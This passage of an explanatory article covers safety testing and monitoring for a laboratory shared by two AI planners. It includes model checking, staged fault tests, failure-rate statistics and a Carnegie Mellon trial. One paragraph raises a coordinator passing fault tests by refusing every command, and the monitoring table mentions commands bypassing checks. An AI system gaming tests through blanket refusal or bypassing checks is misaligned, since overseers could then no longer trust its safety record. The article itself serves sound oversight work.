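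Most of these orders are harmless. For example, it makes no difference whether planner A reads a trace before or after the mobile robot parks. It is hard to find the few that cause harm.

### Searching for a forbidden state

A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified description of a system can reach, and reports any that break a stated rule. For the centrifuge, one such rule is that the lid and the arm must never touch. Suppose planner A's script puts the arm into the centrifuge and planner B's script closes the lid. Both scripts include a sensible check:

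- A1: check that the lid is open. A2: move the arm in.
- B1: check that the arm is clear. B2: close the lid.

There are only six possible orders.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | Planner B's check detects the arm, and the lid stays open. |
| B1, B2, A1, A2 | Planner A's check detects the closed lid, and the arm stays out. |
| A1, B1, A2, B2 | The lid closes on the arm. |
| B1, A1, A2, B2 | The lid closes on the arm. |
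| A1, B1, B2, A2 | The arm hits the closed lid. |
| B1, A1, B2, A2 | The arm hits the closed lid. |

Testing the scripts separately covers only the two safe orders, in which one script finishes before the other starts. The other two-thirds of the possible orders are unsafe, but they may come up only once in thousands of runs if each script acts within milliseconds of its check, so the laboratory could test for weeks without a collision. A model checker would find the problem almost at once and print the steps that lead to it. The laboratory can prevent collisions by having each script hold a lock from its check to the end of its movement, which leaves only the two safe orders.

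The search is fast because the checker records each state once, however many orders lead to it. If a state depended only on how far each ten-step job had got, all 184,756 orders would pass through only 11 × 11 = 121 states. In a model of the deadlock over the arm and the centrifuge, each planner takes one lock, then the other, then releases both. This model has 13 reachable states, and in one of them neither planner can continue. If both planners must lock the centrifuge first, 12 states remain and none is a deadlock.

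Each added detail multiplies the number of possible states. Each of the block's eight positions and the rotor's four places can be empty or hold a vial from either campaign, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 combinations. Including the block's temperature, in one-degree steps from 25 °C to 150 °C, raises the total to about 67 million. A computer can search that many, but every further device multiplies the total, so engineers have to leave some details out.

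The lid model omits some faults that matter. It has no dropped vials or lost messages, its lid can't stick halfway, and its arm never reports success after skipping a movement. Engineers can add such faults as events that may happen at any moment, but only if they have thought of them. The real software can also differ from the model. If the code releases the lock one line too early, the four bad orders become possible again, even though the model passed.

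*Safe-SDL* notes that methods for verifying neural networks remain limited for large planning models. Testers can still check the coordinator without predicting what a planner will choose, by modeling the laboratory so that each planner can send any permitted command at any time. If the coordinator keeps the laboratory out of every forbidden state under those conditions, the result applies to whichever language model the laboratory uses.

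### Five stages of testing

After checking the protocol, the laboratory has to test the actual software and machines. The numbers below are reasonable starting points for the invented laboratory and don't come from a standard.

| Stage | What the laboratory does | It passes when | It goes back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs both planners and the real coordinator with simulated devices and random delays | 10,000 jobs finish without a forbidden state | A forbidden state occurs. The team corrects the protocol and repeats the model check. |
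| Dry runs | Runs both campaigns on the real machines with water | 300 shared jobs finish without a collision, a lost vial or a mix-up | A machine does something that the simulation did not predict. |
| Deliberate faults | Causes faults while both campaigns run on water | Every fault leads to the planned safe state, 20 times out of 20 | A fault gets past all the software checks. |
| Supervised operation | Uses the real chemicals, with a person watching | For four weeks, nobody has to step in to prevent harm | Somebody does have to step in. |
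| Wider autonomy | Runs unattended, adding one kind of operation at a time | There is no final pass, and monitoring continues | An interlock trips unexpectedly, or the record is wrong and nobody can explain why. |

Mistakes made with water do little harm, and a dye makes them visible. If campaign A's water contains a dye and campaign B's does not, colour in one of campaign B's vials reveals a mix-up or a badly rinsed tube. However, water doesn't burn or give off heat of reaction, and it foams far less than Genentech's protein samples did. Passing this stage is therefore good evidence that movement and record-keeping work, but almost no evidence about how the system will handle the real chemistry.

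The most useful faults to test in a shared laboratory involve a second agent. Staff could delay planner A's "open lid" command until its lease has expired, shut down planner A while its vials are in the rotor, or take a vial from the rack without recording it. They should cause each fault before, during and after a movement, because the safe response may differ. They should also write down the expected response beforehand, or they may count any test in which nothing breaks as a pass.

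A coordinator could pass every fault test by refusing all commands, so the laboratory should also require it to complete, say, 95% of ordinary jobs. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* includes this trade-off among its research questions, asking whether safety checks during operation can contain faults and support recovery, and how much they reduce throughput.

The University of Illinois' *Robot Manipulator Safety Rules* are a good model for supervised operation. Anyone who runs new code must watch the robot with a hand on the emergency stop, and a second person must be present whenever a robot performs an autonomous function. A self-driving laboratory eventually has to drop the second rule to run overnight, so it needs a clear standard for when supervision can end.

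The laboratory should also return to earlier stages of testing when the system changes. It should do more dry runs after fitting a new gripper and another model check after adding a rule to the coordinator. If the company behind planner A's language model replaces it with a newer version, the laboratory should return to simulation even though no machine has changed, because the new version may send combinations of commands that the old one never sent.

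### Carnegie Mellon's six faults

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University carried out a small version of the deliberate-fault stage in their trial of the Model Hardware Standard. According to Digital Trends, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments, controlling a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers. noze adds that the plate reader had no programming interface, only on-screen controls. The arm received its instructions through job files placed in a folder. Connecting everything took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation.

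The team then created six faults:

- a missing plate;
- a rotated plate;
- a busy plate reader;
- a disconnected camera;
- a device that could not be reached;
- an active emergency stop.

The system correctly blocked all six before any device moved. The missing and rotated plates are realistic tests because the physical layout differed from the plan. But all of these conditions can exist before a movement starts, when a simple check may be enough to detect them. A plate that slips while the arm is carrying it would be much harder to deal with.

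The trial also had only one agent in charge. The busy reader was the closest case to a conflict between planners, but it is easier to detect that a reader is already busy than that another planner is about to use it. The published summaries omit how many times the team repeated each fault. noze attributes the blocks to limits that the drivers enforce. Those limits should also stop a command from another program that uses the same driver.

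noze itself calls six a small sample. It reports that the team will publish its drivers, which would let others repeat the test with more faults. Anthropic plans to build further safety evaluations with its partners during the preview and to release the findings when it open-sources the standard.

### What a run of successes can rule out

If the six faults had been independent random trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with them at 95% confidence would come from:

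(1 − failure rate)^6 = 0.05

This gives about 39%. A system that missed 39% of faults would still block six in a row about one time in 20. (The 3 ÷ *n* shortcut used for QuEra's laser gives 50% here, because it is accurate only for larger numbers of trials.)

The team chose six different kinds of fault rather than sampling faults at random. If it tried each kind once, the evidence on rotated plates is a single success, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. But one test may be nearly enough for a simple check that always treats a missing plate the same way. The 39% is therefore best read as a warning about the sample size, not as an estimate of how often the system fails.

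Larger samples narrow the range of possible failure rates quickly at first. If the system handles a fault correctly in all 20 trials, the pass mark for each fault in the table, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. If 300 independent runs produced no collisions, the upper limit on the collision rate would be about 1% per run.

Even a 1% chance of collision per trip can be too high. At 144 trips a day, the invented laboratory's mobile robot completes 300 in about two days. If none of those trips ended in a collision, the true rate could still be more than one collision a day. To show directly that collisions happen less than once a year, the laboratory would need about three years without one. The trips also have to be independent and varied. If the robot repeats the same trip with the same rack in the same quiet conditions, 300 trips provide much less evidence than 300 varied ones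 would.

Testing each safeguard separately can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the lock on the space around the handover rack works in all 300 tests, and the mobile robot's scanner stops the robot in all 300 tests where staff put a dummy in its way. Each safeguard probably fails less than 1% of the time, so if their failures are independent, both should fail together on fewer than one trip in 10,000. Showing this directly would take 30,000 trips without a joint failure, instead of 600 tests. But this estimate is wrong if the safeguards share a cause of failure, such as a power dip that makes both restart at once.

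### Earning autonomy through incident-free operation

*Safe-SDL* favours progressive autonomy, in which people give a system more authority in stages. The most obvious way to do this is to require a period of operation without incidents before each stage. This is better than setting a date in advance, because an incident delays the next stage, and it is easy to explain to a safety committee.

Thirty days without an incident would be a weak condition on its own, because incidents could still occur once every ten days on average. A quiet month may also mean that little happened. If campaign B was paused for three weeks, the laboratory gained only about nine days of evidence about sharing. The laboratory should replace the day count with a count of events that could have gone wrong, such as handovers at the rack or nights with both campaigns running.

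Supervision also makes the safety record look better. If a chemist pulls a vial away just before the robot arm crushes it, no incident appears in the log, but at night, with nobody there to intervene, the arm would have crushed the vial. Every intervention that prevents harm during supervised operation should therefore count as a failure.

The condition also gives people a reason not to report problems. A team that needs one more week without incidents before it can run overnight may decide that a bent gripper isn't worth reporting. A laboratory can reduce this temptation by penalizing unreported events more heavily than reported ones, and by letting someone outside the team decide when to increase autonomy.

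A clean record is evidence of safety only for the work that produced it. Three months of LC-MS injections without incident don't show that the system can heat sealed vials safely, so the laboratory should extend authority one operation at a time, after that operation has passed its own fault tests. It should withdraw authority much more quickly, because one serious event is stronger evidence than a quiet month, and returning to supervised operation usually requires little more than staff time.

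### Four benchmarks, mostly for one agent

Standard tests could save each laboratory from inventing its own, but those available cover only part of the problem. Two of them test a model's judgment about safety. LabSafety Bench evaluates general-purpose AI models on laboratory safety. *Safe-SDL* reported in February 2026 that current models showed "significant safety failures" on it, though newer models may do better. LABSHIELD uses questions about a scene shown from several viewpoints to test whether a model recognizes hazards and plans safely, but no robot carries out the answers. These benchmarks can help a laboratory reject an unsuitable planner, but they don't test whether the coordinator would stop a bad command.

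*Labference* (2026), published on 2 November, adds physical action. It tests whether a robot changes its next step after seeing the result of the last one, and scores the choice, the movement and the completed task separately. In one task, the robot has to bring the load on a balance to 200 g. If the balance reads 150 g, the robot should add 50 g. If a weight misses the pan, the reading stays the same and the robot has to try again.

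Models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements sometimes chose the wrong weight but moved it correctly. A system driven by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight. It dropped weights, and it reasoned so slowly that it would be hard to use in practice. Scoring the choice and the movement separately is useful because the first kind of system needs better decisions, while the second needs a better grip and faster reasoning. With only ten trials, the second system's true completion rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

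*Labference* also includes a task that resembles sharing. The robot puts a tube into a rack, the rack moves as if a colleague or another robot had shifted it, and the robot has to retrieve the same tube from among identical ones. This tests whether one robot copes with a change it didn't make, but not how it would work with another agent that also makes decisions.

L3-Bench is the most ambitious design but has no scores yet. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes it as a test of complete experiments, covering physical results, timing, reproducibility, safety violations and recovery from faults. It would compare normal operation with operation under altered measurements, substituted devices and deliberate faults. Results would have to include experiments in which the software rejects a proposed action and report any human help, two rules that would suit any laboratory.

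The "L3" in the name refers to a system that adapts an experiment in response to its measurements. Coordination across several instruments belongs to a fourth level, which the paper leaves for later. One of the paper's questions concerns simultaneous work, but only between a robot arm and instruments under a single AI model, which still needs training.

None of the four appears to test several independent agents on shared equipment. *DPBench*, the test based on the dining philosophers, involves several agents but does not include a laboratory. A shared laboratory can measure the effect of sharing by running two campaigns separately and then together, with the same requests and random seeds. Suppose campaign A alone loses 2 of 100 samples and campaign B alone loses 3 of 100. If they lose 14 of 200 when run together, sharing accounts for roughly nine of the losses. Repeating the comparison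 would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### What to monitor in use

Once the laboratory runs unattended, five measures can reveal a problem before it causes an accident. An unusual fall in any of them can be as worrying as a rise.

| Measure | A rise could mean | A fall could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refused commands | A planner's behaviour has changed, or a rule is too strict. | A check has stopped working, or commands are bypassing it. |
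| Expired leases | Planners are crashing, or the network is losing renewals. | Planners are renewing leases on machines they no longer need. |
| Near misses | Robots are braking later, or routes are busier. | Staff have stopped reporting them. |
| Mismatches between record and sensor | A gripper is slipping, or people are moving vials without recording it. | A camera is sending an old image. |
| Human interventions | A new fault has appeared that the software can't handle. | People are fixing things without logging them. |

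The laboratory should compare each measure with the amount of work done. Forty refused commands in a week could be normal if the planners sent 4,000 but alarming if they sent 200. The laboratory should also record the reason for each refusal. A planner that repeatedly submits jobs to a full LC-MS queue is a nuisance, but one that repeatedly sends commands exceeding a vial's speed rating may have the wrong information about the vial.

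A daily test command can show whether a laboratory's safety checks still work. For example, a technician can repeat the earlier test of the centrifuge's speed rule, in which the coordinator should refuse to spin an empty vial above its registered rating. If the coordinator accepts the request, the technician cancels it and stops new work until somebody finds out why. The rotor should be balanced and otherwise empty, so that the spin does no damage if cancellation fails.

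Near misses are more informative than collisions because there are more of them. If robots must stay 0.5 m apart, the coordinator can log the smallest distance between them on each journey. A drop in the typical minimum from 0.9 m to 0.6 m is a clear warning, even without a collision. An interlock stopping a command that the software should have refused is also a near miss.

Sensors can reveal mismatches only where they are installed, so once a week somebody should choose 20 positions at random and compare the vials there with the record. If the laboratory normally finds two mismatches a week, it would find six by chance less than 2% of the time, so a week with six is worth investigating at once.

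The laboratory should sort human interventions into at least two categories. *Labference* describes an earlier robot benchmark, RoboVQA, that separates corrections to a robot's decisions from physical help with its movements. In the invented laboratory, a chemist who overrules planner A's choice of temperature corrects a decision, while one who frees a stuck vial helps with a movement. The laboratory should narrow planner A's authority if corrections become more common, and repair the arm and repeat the dry runs if physical help does.
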